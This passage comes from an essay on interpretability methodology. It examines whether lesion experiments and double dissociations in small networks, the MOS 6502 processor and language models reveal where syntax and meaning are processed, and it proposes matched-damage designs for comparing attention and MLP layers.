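### How far do the small networks undermine the method?

Malharin and colleagues report that when Plaut returned to this network in 1995, damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections it removed. They looked for the same effect in a network without intermediate or clean-up units, where letters connected directly to semantic units and semantic units connected to each other. They trained the network ten times from different starting weights and made ten copies of each trained network, for a total of 100 simulated patients.

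Removing connections between letters and meaning usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage from 10 to 80%, some of the 100 networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among semantic units produced only the second pattern, a greater deficit on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count the mixed result from the first kind of damage as a double dissociation, because the classic argument needs only two patients with opposite deficits.

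This is a good objection to relying on two patients, but it is much weaker against experiments on language models, because researchers can repeat a lesion with many random selections of weights and report the average. In this network, the average had a clear direction.

Bullinaria argues in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that many double dissociations in small networks are artefacts of network size. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single connection sometimes contributed more to an output than the total from all connections, because the others partly cancelled it. Removing such a connection could reverse the answer, so in effect it acted as its own module. This rarely happened with 100 hidden units. In earlier simulations by Bullinaria and Nick Chater, apparent double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew.

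Bullinaria accepts Plaut and Shallice's result but sees the dispute as mostly about the word "module", since their two pathways have different functions. This seems right for questions of location. The lesions did reveal a real difference between the pathways, and researchers would be wrong only if they called one the store of concrete words and the other the store of abstract words.

Bullinaria also produced a crossover in a larger network with no division of labour. The network had 100 hidden units and learned 200 items that followed a rule and 20 exceptions. When the exceptions came up about 30 times as often in training, light damage destroyed mostly regular items and heavy damage mostly exceptions. Bullinaria obtained a full crossover by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections at carefully chosen severities.

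Word frequency could cause a similar problem in language models. Agreement tests often depend on very common words such as "is" and "are", while tests of word meaning depend more on rarer content words. So if damage lowers scores on one kind of test more than the other, the cause might be how often the words appeared in the training data.

Davies defends double dissociations by arguing that neuropsychologists, like other scientists, look for the best explanation of the evidence rather than for proof. A double dissociation can make one theory more plausible than another without ruling out every alternative. Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be informative if no model in a whole class can reproduce it.

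The best explanation depends on background assumptions, and Davies lists three: the mind consists of partly independent components, damage removes components without creating new ones, and all healthy people have the same basic architecture. The first assumption is itself in question for language models. Self-repair is consistent with the second because it uses components that already exist, but the remaining components may not work as they did before the damage. The third is safe when researchers damage copies of one model, but doubtful when they compare a lesion in one model with a probe in another.

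### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even a perfect double dissociation does not test premise 4. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers, which has 3,510 transistors of the kind they modelled. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

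They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. By the usual logic, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong and another whose loss stops only Space Invaders are a perfect double dissociation.

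Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to circuits with simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, and one game happens to need a circuit that another doesn't. The result probably wouldn't apply to a fourth game. The games are also stored in memory outside the processor, which reads their instructions one at a time, so a "Donkey Kong transistor" contains no part of Donkey Kong.

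The same could be true of an attention head that copies the subject's number to the verb. Damaging it might ruin agreement and leave word similarity intact, but it would be wrong to say that the head stores syntax if the number comes from the noun's embedding.

The converse also fails, because a model can do without a part whose information another part duplicates.

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor did only one thing, such as the same arithmetic operation at every step. Researchers can get closer to this with language models than with brains. Sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural isolate one step of language processing much better than a request to describe a happy memory.

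### Readable in the middle, vulnerable near the start

Premise 4 also matters for two results that seem to contradict each other about where a model processes meaning. Acevedo and colleagues could read meaning best in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3, but when Roll and colleagues damaged much smaller models, semantic symptoms came mainly from earlier layers.

One explanation is that the two experiments measure different things. A probe or a comparison of vectors measures what has accumulated in the residual stream so far, whereas a lesion removes what one layer adds and disrupts every later layer that depends on it. For example, five layers might each add a fifth of the readable information about a sentence's meaning, with each layer needing what the previous one added.

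| Layer | Meaning readable after this layer | Meaning lost if this layer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |

Readability peaks at layer 5 and vulnerability at layer 1, although all five layers contribute equally. Roll and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why lesion results differ from those of studies that predict human brain activity from a model's vectors, which usually get the best results from middle to late layers. They suggest that lesions show which layers are causally necessary, while the brain studies show which layers contain the information.

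The number of later layers that depend on a damaged layer can't explain the whole pattern of symptoms. If it did, every type of symptom would peak with damage near the input, but phonological and fluency symptoms peaked with damage past the middle of the network. Symptoms in the same category also had more similar depth curves (an average correlation of 0.52) than symptoms in different categories (0.23).

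The scoring may explain part of the late peak. A response that only repeats "the" can't contain a false start, so severe early damage may hide the symptoms that appear after milder damage.

Model size is another possible reason, since DeepSeek-V3 has several hundred times as many parameters as the models that Roll and colleagues damaged. But it is unlikely to be the main reason, because Acevedo and colleagues saw much the same pattern in models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, although the peak came earlier in one of them.

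Training may matter too. In checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9b, the share of the sentence vectors accounted for by semantic averages grew later in training than the share accounted for by syntactic averages. Comparing readability with damage in models of a similar size doesn't help yet, because damaging single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no symptoms to map.

The tests differ even more than the models. Acevedo and colleagues use "semantic" to mean that paraphrases of short sentences have similar vectors, while Roll and colleagues use it to cover unclear meaning and invented words in text written by a damaged model. A model could represent a question's meaning well and still write an unclear answer because its grammar or word choice has failed.

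The mismatch probably comes mainly from the difference between what a layer is needed for and what can be read from it, since that would produce a mismatch even within one model and with a single test. Differences between the tests may well contribute, while the difference in model size looks least important. Researchers could check this by damaging an early layer of a one-billion-parameter model and measuring how similar the representations of paraphrases are in its central layers. If the central layers depend on the early layer for this information, the similarity should drop. If the similarity stays the same while the model's answers become unclear, the two experiments were measuring different kinds of meaning.

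### What a convincing comparison needs

To compare attention with the MLP layers fairly, researchers should match the damage by its overall effect rather than by the number of weights. They could damage each part until the model's perplexity on ordinary text rises by the same amount, as Kong and colleagues did for two groups of neurons. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't fully match attention and MLP damage by impact across all models and layers.

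The syntactic and semantic tests also need to be matched. Minimal pairs would work for both, with one set contrasting "goes" with "go" and the other contrasting a sensible noun with an absurd one of the same grammatical number. Guessing would then score 50% on each. Researchers could select items so that the intact model is equally accurate on both sets, with similar margins, sentence lengths and word frequencies. The intact model's accuracy should ideally be well below 100%, because considerable damage may not lower a score near the maximum.

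Since no match will be perfect, researchers should damage each part in small steps and plot the syntax score against the semantics score at every step. If both tests depend on one store, all the points lie on a single curve, whichever part is damaged and however hard each test is. In the shared-store example, any damage that lowers syntax to 93.3% must lower semantics to 69.1%. If attention damage and MLP damage each lowered syntax to 93.3%, but attention damage left semantics at 80% and MLP damage left it at 60%, one store could not explain both results. A single level of damage gives only one point per part, which is too few to show whether the parts follow the same curve.

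As a baseline, researchers would remove randomly chosen weights from the whole model until perplexity had risen by the same amount, repeat this with many selections, and plot those points too. They would also need several random selections within attention and within the MLP layers, because a single selection may include a few unusually important weights. If the points for attention fall within the spread of the points for random damage, then random damage of the same severity causes similar syntax losses, and the losses give no reason to think syntax is stored in attention.
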